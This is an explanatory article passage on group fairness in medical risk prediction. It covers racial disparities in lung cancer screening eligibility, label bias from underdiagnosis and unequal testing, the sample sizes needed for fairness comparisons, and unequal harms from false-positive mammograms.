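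Some of the best evidence on this question comes from the Multiethnic Cohort, which enrolled people in California and Hawaii between 1993 and 1996. Aredo, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Lung Cancer Screening*, found that only 43.3% of 5,900 members who had smoked and developed lung cancer would have qualified for screening under the 2021 rule. Choi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, then studied all 105,261 members with a smoking history, of whom 1,464 developed lung cancer within six years. The table combines the two studies. Its sensitivities are from Aredo and colleagues, whose Pacific group includes only Native Hawaiians.

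| Group | Average pack-years | Lung cancer within six years | Eligible under the 2021 rule | Sensitivity of the 2021 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 16.1 | 2.2% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| Latino | 13.0 | 0.7% | 15.7% | 37.3% |
| Japanese American | 19.8 | 1.2% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 20.1 | 1.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% |
| White | 22.2 | 1.5% | 30.2% | 49.6% |

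The rule has almost the same sensitivity for Black and Latino people, but probably for different reasons. Black smokers had the most lung cancer of any group, yet fewer of them qualified than White smokers. A rule that followed risk would have made more of them eligible. This rule is faulty because it gives a pack-year the same weight for everyone, even though Black participants developed more cancer after smoking less.

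Latino smokers had about half the lung cancer rate of White smokers and were about half as likely to qualify for screening. Choi and colleagues therefore dispute earlier studies that treated low Latino eligibility as a disparity in itself. They counted the eligible people in each group for every cancer in that group, including cancers in people who did not qualify, and found 20.3 for White people, 21.0 for Latinos and 9.5 for Black people. By this measure, only Black people were badly underserved relative to their risk.

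A lottery could equalize the number of eligible people per cancer, because this ratio measures how many people get scans but not whether they are the ones with cancer. Latinos had as many eligible people per cancer as White people did, but the rule still caught fewer of their cancers. This could mean that cancers in Latinos are spread among light smokers at low risk, like those in group B, or that pack-years are a poor guide to which Latino smokers are at high risk.

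Other evidence gives less reason for concern about the rule. *A Feasible Path to Reductions in Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Ritzwoller, 2022) describes a study by Pu and colleagues of 912 lung cancer patients in the Detroit area. Under the 2013 rule, 52% of White patients and 42% of Black patients would have qualified for screening. Under the 2021 rule, 65% and 63% would have, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Ritzwoller also notes that smoking patterns have changed in the 30 years since the Multiethnic Cohort began. The size of the Black–White gap today is therefore uncertain.

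### Replacing pack-years with a risk model

Aredo and colleagues tested PLCOm2012, one of the two models in the English programme, at the programme's 1.51% threshold. Overall sensitivity rose from 43.3% to 75.7%, and it rose in every group. The gap between White and Black people shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 5.1. But the gap between White and Latino people grew from 12.4 points to 28.6, because sensitivity rose to only 54.5% for Latino people, compared with about 83% for White people.

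The change would find many more cancers in Latino people, although it would look like a step backwards if judged by the Latino gap. But these figures make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the study included only people with cancer and could not measure how many more healthy people the model would send for scans.

Part of the Latino gap came from errors in the model. When Choi and colleagues divided Latino participants into ten groups by predicted risk, the observed risk rose about two and a half times as fast as PLCOm2012 predicted. The model also understated risk for Japanese Americans and Pacific Islanders. Choi and colleagues re-estimated its terms for race and ethnicity, which brought the predictions much closer to the observed risks, though they used data from the same cohort. They then set the threshold at 1.3% so that the model would select 24% of the cohort, the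 same share as the 2021 rule.

With the same number of scans, the corrected model found 67.2% of the cancers that appeared within six years, compared with 57.7% under the rule. The number needed to screen fell from 30 to 26. Eligibility among Black people rose from 21.4% to 35.7%, in line with their higher risk. Latino eligibility fell from 15.7% to 11.9%, but the model still found more Latino cancers than the rule did. Evidently, many Latino smokers at low risk had qualified for scans under the rule, while others at higher risk had not.

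A risk model also needs more information than a rule based on age and smoking. Ritzwoller cites a study of five American health systems in which 54% of insured current or former smokers had no record of pack-years and quitting dates. PLCOm2012 also requires education and family history of cancer, and doctors are even less likely to have usable records of those.

### Counting years of smoking instead

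A simpler change would be to count years of smoking and ignore cigarettes per day. In the Multiethnic Cohort, Black participants had smoked for slightly longer than White participants on average (23.6 years compared with 22.9) but smoked fewer cigarettes a day (12.5 compared with 17.6). Pack-years therefore make Black participants' smoking look much lighter.

Su and colleagues (2025), in *Eligibility and Prognostic Performance of Smoking Duration-Based Versus Pack-Year-Based*, tested a minimum of 30 years of smoking in the same cohort. It made 30.4% of Black people, 28.8% of White people and 25.1% of Latinos eligible. Sensitivity rose in every group and specificity fell. Some of this was because more of the cohort qualified for screening, 27.5% instead of 24.0%.

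When set to select 27.5% as well, the corrected PLCOm2012 had better overall sensitivity and specificity than the 30-year rule. But it selected only 14.4% of Latinos, and its sensitivity for them was 59.7%, compared with 69.8% for the 30-year rule.

Of the cohort's 21,383 Latino participants, 159 developed lung cancer within six years. The 30-year rule would scan an estimated 2,290 more of these participants than the model and find about 16 more cancers, or one for every 140 or so extra people scanned. The model's threshold in this comparison was a risk of 1.1%, or one cancer for every 91 people at the threshold. The extra scans would therefore find fewer cancers per person scanned than scanning people just below the model's threshold. A programme might still choose the 30-year rule because a doctor can apply it in a few seconds, but its higher sensitivity among Latino participants is a weak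 reason to do so.

### Setting different criteria for each group

Policymakers could also give each group its own screening criteria. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 proposal by Aldrich and colleagues to set the minimum at 20 pack-years for Black smokers and 30 for White smokers. In 2021 the Task Force set it at 20 for everyone. Earlier modelling by members of Young's team had suggested that loosening the criteria for all groups would not reduce the absolute differences between groups in the share of lung cancer deaths prevented.

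A different approach is to include race in the model that determines eligibility. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) note in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* that Black people have a higher risk of lung cancer despite smoking less, and develop it younger. The team studied LYFS-CT, which estimates how much life a person would gain from screening. Removing race from the model made fewer Black people eligible, according to AuntMinnie's *Thoughtful data use should go into lung cancer screening eligibility*. An alternative that Landy's team calls counterfactual eligibility made more Black people eligible without excluding anyone who already qualified. Landy and colleagues also proposed a model that guarantees minority groups at least the same screening rate as White people, according to Coots and colleagues.

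To find out what equality between groups would require, Young and colleagues, including Landy, applied LYFS-CT to a national survey representing 44 million Americans aged 50 to 80 who have smoked. They started with a threshold recommended by the American College of Chest Physicians, under which people qualify if they can expect to gain at least 16.2 days of life from screening. This is an average, since most people gain nothing and a few gain years. The researchers then calculated the separate threshold each group would need to get 65% of the years of life that screening all its smokers could save.

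| Group | Eligible at 16.2 days | Share of possible life gained at 16.2 days | Threshold for a 65% share | People screened per 10 years of life gained, at 16.2 days | The same, with separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 7% | 26% | 6.5 days | 164 | 285 |
| Asian | 9% | 35% | 7.3 days | 158 | 259 |
| White | 20% | 54% | 12.6 days | 127 | 148 |
| Black | 27% | 60% | 13.8 days | 128 | 138 |

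With separate thresholds, a Hispanic person who could expect to gain seven days would qualify, while a Black person who could expect to gain 13 would not. Young and colleagues conclude that guidelines cannot both treat people with the same expected benefit alike and achieve equal sensitivity, because expected benefit is distributed differently in each group. They leave the choice to the committees that write guidelines but warn that equal sensitivity could harm people in groups that benefit less.

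The exact figures are uncertain, but the argument does not depend on them. Young and colleagues assumed that LYFS-CT is accurate for everyone, although both models inside it are less well calibrated for Asian Americans than for White Americans. They also assumed that everyone who qualifies gets screened, but only about 20% do.

### Miss rates among heavy smokers in a trial

Coots and colleagues did a similar exercise for missed cancers. They used data from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) and the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, a model with a recommended threshold of 2%. The last column shows the thresholds that would give every group a miss rate of about 15%.

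| Group | Share with a risk above 2% | Miss rate at 2% | Threshold for a miss rate of about 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.3% |

To equalise miss rates, the programme would scan a Hispanic person with a 1.2% risk and refuse a scan to a Black person with a 2.2% risk. Coots and colleagues argue that this would harm members of every group. Some Hispanic and Asian people would have scans, and perhaps biopsies, they would be better off without, while some Black and White people would miss scans likely to help them. Equalising screening rates would have an even stronger effect. To match the 62% of White people above the threshold, the programme would need thresholds of 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian people and about 2.6% for Black people.

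The trial recruited only heavy smokers, so these miss rates do not describe smokers in general. Pfohl and colleagues' results indicate that if entry to a study depends only on a model's inputs, such as smoking, the best model with group membership as an input remains calibrated in the wider population, but its sensitivity can change because the mix of risks is different. A population with more light smokers will have more cancers below the threshold, so the miss rates would probably be higher. In the Multiethnic Cohort, which included light smokers, the corrected PLCOm2012 missed about a third of cancers even with a threshold of 1.3%.

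Coots and colleagues use the same reasoning against researchers who want to loosen the Task Force's criteria because the criteria miss more cancers in Black people. They say this argument overlooks differences in how risk is distributed. But in their own data, more Black people than White people are at high risk, so a programme that selected people by risk would be expected to miss a smaller share of Black people's cancers, as the model did in the trial. The distribution of risk therefore cannot justify a rule that misses a larger share, as the 2021 rule did in the Multiethnic Cohort.

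### Sixteen models in 641,830 people

The trial analysis also assumes that the model's estimates are right in each group. The largest test of that assumption is Feng, Guida and colleagues' *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (2026). They tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 with a history of smoking, drawn from 12 long-running studies. Of these participants, 585,787 were White, 39,872 Black, 9,781 Hispanic and 6,390 Asian.

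*Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) reports that all 16 models underestimated lung cancer risk in Black participants. Eleven of them predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred in this group. Fifteen models also underestimated risk in White participants. The predicted totals for Hispanic and Asian participants were roughly right, but smaller numbers made these results less certain. Fifteen models ranked Black participants by risk less accurately than White participants, and 13 ranked Asian participants less accurately than any other group.

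Feng and colleagues then adjusted each model's threshold so that it selected 38% of participants, the same share as the 2021 rule. This cancels out any underestimate that affects all groups equally, because the threshold moves down with the scores. It doesn't help a group whose risk the model underestimates more than everyone else's. That may be why only six of the 16 models improved both eligibility (to 37–43%) and sensitivity (to 68–77%) for Black participants. None meaningfully improved either measure for Hispanic or Asian participants.

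All the models were more efficient than the 2021 rule. The number needed to screen averaged 36.5 with PLCOm2012 and 40.1 with LYFS-CT, the two best results, compared with 54.7 under the rule (epocrates, *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria*, 2026). Every model also reduced the differences in efficiency between the groups. But no strategy could achieve the best eligibility, sensitivity and efficiency at once while also narrowing the gaps between groups. Feng and colleagues prioritised efficiency, and epocrates points out that a preference for equal eligibility or equal sensitivity would have favoured other models.

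Equal efficiency is also a questionable goal. Like positive predictive value, the number needed to screen can differ between groups even if every risk estimate is accurate and every group has the same threshold, because some groups have more people far above the threshold. The smaller differences are encouraging, but they do not prove that the models treat the groups more fairly.

The underestimate for Black people matters more, and it strengthens the case against equal miss rates in the trial. If a model predicts only 75 cancers for every 100 that occur among Black people, a stated threshold of 2% is in effect about 2.7% for them. Raising the stated threshold to 2.3% to equalize miss rates would raise the effective one to about 3.1%. Coots and colleagues' model may not have had this fault among the trial's participants, but someone should check before anyone changes the threshold.

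The size of the underestimate is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues weighted participants differently in another analysis, the models' predictions for Black people were generally closer to the number of cancers observed. Their results also differ from those of Choi and colleagues, who found that PLCOm2012 understated risk for Latinos and Japanese Americans. One reason may be that the two teams used different measures. Feng and colleagues compared the total number of predicted cancers with the total observed, and these totals can match even when a model underestimates risk for the people at highest risk and overestimates it for the rest.

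### How to tell the two explanations apart

In lung cancer screening, both explanations are partly right. The 2021 rule's low sensitivity for Black smokers in the Multiethnic Cohort reflects a fault in the rule. PLCOm2012's low sensitivity for Latinos came partly from a fault in the model and partly from their lower risk, since far fewer Latinos than White people qualified even after Choi and colleagues corrected the model.

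The most useful check is calibration within each group, especially near the threshold. Suppose that B has the same risks as A, with 5,000 people at 4%, but the model omits some exposure and gives 3,000 of them a score of 1%. The scores in B then look the same as before, with 2,000 people at 4% and 8,000 at 1%. But the 8,000 will have 170 cancers instead of the 80 that their scores predict. Their real risk averages 2.1%, which is above the threshold, and a calibration check would expose the error.

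If the model passes that check, the distribution of its scores shows what sensitivity to expect:

expected sensitivity = (sum of risks at or above the threshold) / (sum of all risks)

With the accurate model, the formula gives a sensitivity of 80/160, or 50%, for B, which matches what the programme observes. The low sensitivity then results from how risk is spread across the group. With the faulty model, the formula still gives 50%, but the programme finds only 80 of 250 cancers, or 32%, and a shortfall like this means that the scores are wrong.

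A model can pass both checks because it leaves out important risk factors. For example, a model that ignored smoking and gave everyone in B the average risk of 1.6% would pass with an expected and observed sensitivity of zero. To rule this out, researchers have to try better inputs or data from the group itself. Feng and colleagues' results suggest this is worth doing for Asian Americans. According to epocrates, the ALARM model, built with data from a Chinese population, ranked Asian participants by risk more accurately than any of the Western models.

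These checks are reliable only if each group has enough cancers, and the Multiethnic Cohort had only 159 among Latinos within six years. They also rely on recorded diagnoses, so the results can be misleading if doctors are less likely to find the disease in one group than in another.

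## Can sensitivity be compared when some groups are diagnosed less often?

To calculate a model's sensitivity, researchers need to know who has the disease, but medical records show only who has been diagnosed. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, note that around 30% of people with type 2 diabetes in England have no diagnosis. If doctors miss more disease in one group than in another, the records have *label bias*, meaning an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. The model can then appear more sensitive in the group where it is actually less sensitive.

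### How missing diagnoses raise measured sensitivity

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people with cancer, and a model flags 80 of them in each group. Everyone the model flags gets a scan, which finds the cancer. The other 20 in each group get no scan, so their cancers enter the records only if a doctor finds them later. Doctors eventually diagnose all 20 in A but only 10 in B, where it is harder to see a doctor. The last column shows what happens in A if screening also finds 20 slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

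| | Group A | Group B | Group A with 20 harmless cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found after the model flags someone | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Missed cancers that doctors diagnose later | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Missed cancers that nobody diagnoses | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 80/90 = 89% | 100/120 = 83% |

The model is equally sensitive in both groups, but its measured sensitivity is higher in B because half of the cases it misses there are never diagnosed. A hospital that wanted to equalize measured sensitivity might lower A's threshold, which would give more scans to the group that already has better care.

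This problem is called incomplete verification. People with a positive result have the test that settles whether they are sick, while most people with a negative result do not. If s is the true sensitivity and r is the share of missed cases that doctors later diagnose, then:

measured sensitivity = s / [s + r × (1 − s)]

If a model finds only half of a group's cancers, and doctors later diagnose only a fifth of the cancers it missed, its measured sensitivity would be 83%.

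Missing diagnoses do not always distort measured sensitivity. Researchers often test a model on old records from a time when nobody acted on its scores. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with cancer score above the threshold. If the records miss a quarter of the cancers in patients above the threshold and a quarter in those below it, measured sensitivity is 60/75, still 80%. But doctors tend to test people with obvious risk factors, and a model gives high scores to many of the same people. The missed cancers are therefore likely to be mostly in patients below the threshold, which makes measured sensitivity too high.

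Overdiagnosis also raises measured sensitivity. In the last column, it rises by three points although nobody is better off, and 20 people may have had treatment they did not need. If one group has more overdiagnosis than another, perhaps because its members are older, its measured sensitivity will rise more. One check is to count the cancers that appear between screening rounds, because finding dangerous cancers earlier should reduce that number but finding harmless ones does not.

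### When cost stands in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of label bias in medicine. American health systems used a commercial program to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer chose to have it predict their medical costs.

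The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

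A calibration check based on costs would have shown little wrong. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program did not use race, but it was still biased because it used cost as the outcome.

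Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores on each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
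| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group, to 26.7%. The study's most quoted result is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5% among patients who automatically qualify. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a working model could achieve. But the study measured illness by the number of chronic illnesses, which also depends on diagnosis. If doctors overlooked more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the real gap in health was larger than the study found.

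The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to a combination of health and cost, this difference fell by 84%, to 7,758.

In 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health care algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. But checking whether the model used race as an input would not have revealed the fault in this program, which was the choice of cost as an outcome. Researchers have since studied errors that are harder to see, including diagnoses that are missing because nobody ordered a test.

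### Unequal test ordering

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how unequal testing can cause label bias. Developers often assume that patients without a test result do not have the disease. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick members are wrongly labelled healthy. A model trained on these labels can underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who follow the model will continue to undertest the group.

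Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, looked for unequal testing in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. This left 94,320 visits in Boston, where the testing rates were:

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
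| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, which detects infection | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, which detects heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The pattern was similar in Michigan. The gaps are small, and they were much larger before matching (9.1 percentage points for blood counts in Boston). But Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures in relative terms, so the records used to train a model to predict serious infections could be missing some of their cases. For heart damage, any bias might be in the opposite direction.

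The study can't show how many diagnoses were missing. Some of the extra tests on White patients may have been unnecessary, and the records do not include doctors' reasons for ordering each test.

### When the fault is in an input

The information a model uses to make its predictions can also be less complete for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%).

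Reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants, probably because many Black participants who reported no family history actually had one. A model without race gave the absence of a reported family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk.

Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ by race. Black participants, who made up 69.1% of the sample, went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk hardly improved, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the change mainly affected who would qualify for screening.

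This remedy requires reasonably complete outcome data. Zink and colleagues combined follow-up surveys with cancer registries and death records, and their main finding held when they defined the cancer outcome in other ways. Adding race can correct for a faulty input, but if the records had lacked many of Black participants' cancers, it could have made the model underestimate Black people's risk.

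### Why calibration and net benefit have the same weakness

Suppose the members of a group have a 2% risk of lung cancer, but doctors diagnose only three quarters of the cases. A model trained on the records will estimate their risk at 1.5%, and it will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records. That estimate is just below England's PLCOm2012 threshold of 1.51%, so they would not be offered a scan. A model that correctly estimated their risk at 2% would fail the calibration check, and adjusting it to match the records would make it less accurate.

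Unlike sensitivity, net benefit is not affected by cancers that the model misses and nobody diagnoses, because its formula does not include false negatives. In the example at the start of this section, A and B would have the same net benefit if they had the same numbers of people and false positives.

But if a flagged person's cancer is missing from the records, that person counts as a false positive instead of a true positive. In a group of 10,000 with 90 true positives and 990 false positives, the net benefit at a 5% threshold is 38. If 20 of the 90 cancers are missing from the records, it falls to 17, and the model looks less useful in the group with worse records. Overdiagnosis has the opposite effect, because net benefit counts each harmless cancer the model flags as a full success.

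Underdiagnosis also distorts subgroup net benefit, which depends on how much disease a group has. If this group had 100 cancers but the records contained only 70, its starting value would be 9,930 instead of 9,900. The group would look healthier than it is, and a hospital that wanted to help the worst-off group might overlook it.

### People who are missing from the data

Undiagnosed people may also be absent from a dataset, for example if it comes from a specialist clinic they never reached. Pfohl and colleagues examined this case as well as representative data in their 2025 analysis. In one simulation, sick people had a 50% chance of entering the data if they belonged to one group and a 25% chance if they belonged to the other. Healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance.

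With those figures, the best possible model would score a person with a true risk of 2% at about 1.3% in the first group and 0.6% in the second. Both scores would look perfectly calibrated in the data. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect such an error from the data without knowing how people came to be included. If inclusion depends on disease but not on group, the scores are still wrong, though the same score means the same risk in every group.

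Sensitivity can still be compared when some groups are diagnosed less often. It is calculated only from sick people, so the number missing does not bias it as long as those in the data are typical of the sick people in their group. That is often doubtful, since people with severe symptoms are more likely to reach a clinic.

Training a model only on patients who had the relevant test avoids treating untested people as healthy, but the University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* warns that such a model might be inaccurate for less ill patients.

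### Estimating the missing diagnoses

Another option is to keep the untested patients and estimate which of them were sick. TechTarget reports that the Michigan researchers developed an algorithm that does this using information such as vital signs and race.

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues use the stage of disease at diagnosis as a further clue that a group is underdiagnosed. If doctors find most of a group's cases late, they have probably been missing early ones. The researchers assume that a disease moves from an early to a late stage and never back. From the dates and results of tests, they estimate how quickly the disease appears and progresses, and how often different kinds of people get tested. They then estimate who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group, and train the risk model on those estimates.

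The researchers applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of being tested in any six-month period, and women had 31% lower odds than men. People who were not White had higher odds than White people, possibly because of other illnesses that the analysis did not include. They estimated that only 58% of people with kidney disease had a diagnosis after five years.

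Among people without diabetes, disease was 55% more common than an ordinary model predicted. Removing ethnicity, sex and deprivation from the model did not change this, but the corrected model reduced the error to 1%. This reduction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction method also estimated many of the cases used to check the predictions. If its assumptions were wrong, both the model and the test would contain the same mistake.

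Simulations are a better test because the researchers know who has the disease. When all the assumptions held, actual disease in the underdiagnosed group exceeded predictions by 34% before the correction and by about 1% after it. But when the diagnostic test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, a 20% excess remained after correction. When the disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the corrected model overestimated that group's risk. Late diagnosis can result from either too little testing or faster progression, and the method cannot easily distinguish the two.

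### How many cases a comparison needs

Even with perfect records, a small group may have too few cases for a useful comparison. If a group has 30 cancers and the model finds 27, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. If the model found 23 of 30 cancers in another group, a sensitivity of 77%, the difference between the groups would not be statistically significant.

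A study may be too small to detect a difference between groups, so researchers who treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that a model is fair are making a mistake. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* and recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would accept. They can call the groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit.

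For their main calculations, Watson and colleagues accepted any ratio between two groups' sensitivities from 0.80 to 1.25. They assumed that the true sensitivity was 75% in both groups and that a quarter of the people belonged to the disadvantaged group. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, a study would need about:

- 1,200 people if 25% had the disease
- 3,100 people if 10% had it
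- 30,700 people if 1% had it

At a prevalence of 1%, which is realistic for cancer screening, the study would include about 77 sick people from the disadvantaged group. Even then, the accepted range is the lenient one that Ganta and colleagues used for their cancer mortality model. Watson and colleagues suggest that a ratio of at least 0.95 might be more suitable. By the same formula, meeting that threshold would require about 580,000 people at that prevalence.

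The result can also depend on whether researchers compare sensitivities or miss rates, although one is 100% minus the other. Watson and colleagues took figures from Khor and colleagues' study of colorectal cancer recurrence and compared White patients with everyone else. A study with 4,230 patients had a high chance of showing that sensitivities were equivalent but almost no chance of showing that miss rates were. This is because the ratio between the two groups' rates had to fall between 0.80 and 1.25, which is a much stricter limit for a miss rate of 7% than for a sensitivity of 93%.

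A larger sample does not remove label bias. With a million people in group B, researchers would get a very precise estimate of 89%, but the true sensitivity would still be 80%.

### Finding the cases that records miss

Following people for longer gives doctors more time to diagnose the cancers that a model missed. If doctors diagnosed five more of B's missed cancers over the next few years, measured sensitivity would fall from 89% to 84%, closer to the truth. But new cancers also develop during that time. If 15 appeared among people the model had not flagged, and researchers counted them as misses, measured sensitivity would fall further, to 73%. Longer follow-up also helps less in a group whose members still can't see a doctor.

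Cancer registries can show diagnoses made at other hospitals, which matters if one group moves or changes doctors more often. In the study that Zink and colleagues used, only about 68% of participants completed the follow-up surveys, so surveys alone could have missed many cancers. Death records can add cancers that doctors identified only at death, but neither source includes cancers that nobody diagnosed.

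The most direct remedy is to scan a random sample of people whom the model did not flag. Suppose group B has 9,000 such people, 20 of whom have missed cancers, and researchers scan 1,000 of them. On average they would find about two cancers, and each would represent nine missed cancers in the group. But in about one sample in ten they would find none and estimate sensitivity at 100%. If they found four, they would estimate it at 69%.

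Researchers can get more precise results by scanning a larger share of people just below the threshold, where missed cancers are more common, and adjusting for this in the calculation. They would still expose people to scans that are unjustified under the programme's criteria, and some of the cancers they found would be harmless. The estimate could also be wrong if people who agreed to a scan were healthier than those who refused, especially if that difference was larger in one group than in another.

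## Does a false positive do the same harm in every group?

Even with perfect records, a false positive rate measures only the share of healthy people a model flags, not what happens to them afterwards. Most of those flagged have another scan and learn that they are well. Some have a biopsy or an operation, which may injure them. They may also face a bill, worry for months or stop coming for screening.

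Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 people without lung cancer, and a screening programme has a false positive rate of 10% in both. In group A, doctors perform an invasive procedure, such as a needle biopsy, after 5% of false positives, and 10% of those procedures cause a complication, such as a collapsed lung. In group B, doctors perform an invasive procedure after 10% of false positives, and 20% of those procedures cause a complication.

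| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of false alarms that lead to a procedure | 5% | 10% |
| Procedures | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of procedures that cause a complication | 10% | 20% |
| People with a complication | 50 | 200 |

The false positive rates are equal, but a healthy person in B is four times as likely to be injured. The calculation is:

complications per healthy person = false positive rate × procedures per false alarm × complications per procedure

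A difference in any of the three terms can make screening more harmful for one group. Because the terms multiply, two moderate differences can produce a large difference in harm. The remedy depends on which term differs. A better scanner may reduce false alarms, for example, but it will not make a biopsy safer.

### More false alarms

*Outcomes by Race in Breast Cancer Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Alsheik, Blount and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary digital mammograms with tomosynthesis, which builds a nearly three-dimensional picture from several low-dose X-rays. The study covered 385,503 women at 63 American imaging centres in three health systems. The recall rate is the share of mammograms after which the radiologist wants more tests. The last two columns cover a shorter period, for which the cancer records were complete.

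| Group | Recall rate, ordinary mammogram | Recall rate, tomosynthesis | Cancers per 1,000 screens, tomosynthesis | False alarms per cancer found, tomosynthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 18 |
| Black | 10.6% | 8.6% | 4.9 | 17 |
| Asian | 12.6% | 10.2% | 4.6 | 22 |

With tomosynthesis, Black and White women had almost the same results. But only 56% of Black women's screens used tomosynthesis, compared with 71% of White women's. Across both methods, the recall rate was about 9.5% for Black women and 9.0% for White women. If Black women had received tomosynthesis as often as White women, and their recall rate for each method had not changed, their overall rate would have been about 9.2%. Unequal access to tomosynthesis accounts for more than half of the gap, although this is a rough estimate because the three health systems served different mixes of women.

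Asian women had the most recalls with either method. Alsheik and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, 68% of Asian women had dense breasts, compared with 49% of White women and 40% of Black women, and dense breasts are harder to read on a mammogram. Second, Asian women had gone longer between screens. Almost half had only one mammogram during the study, and recalls were about twice as common among women with one mammogram as among women with several.

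A single round of screening understates the harm, because women come back for years. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. With yearly tomosynthesis, 6.8% of mammograms led to a false-positive recall. If that chance were the same every time, about 51% of women would have at least one in ten years (1 − 0.932¹⁰). Ho and colleagues' own estimate, which allows for differences between women, was 49.6%. The risk varied a great deal with age and breast density:

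| Women having yearly tomosynthesis | At least one false-positive recall in ten years | At least one false-positive biopsy recommendation in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 40–49 | 60.8% | 13.2% |
| Aged 50–59 | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Aged 60–69 | 44.0% | 10.2% |
| Aged 70–79 | 39.8% | 9.1% |
| Aged 40–49, almost entirely fatty breasts | 31.0% | 4.8% |
| Aged 40–49, extremely dense breasts | 67.3% | 15.4% |

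Ho and colleagues found that among women in their forties, those with the densest breasts were about twice as likely as those with the least dense to have a false-positive recall, and three times as likely to have a false-positive biopsy recommendation. The researchers left out first mammograms, which cause the most false alarms, so the true totals are higher. They did not break the results down by race.

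Replacing ordinary yearly mammograms with tomosynthesis reduced the ten-year chance of a false-positive recall from 56.3% to 49.6%. Screening every two years instead of every year had a larger effect, reducing it from 49.6% to 35.7%.

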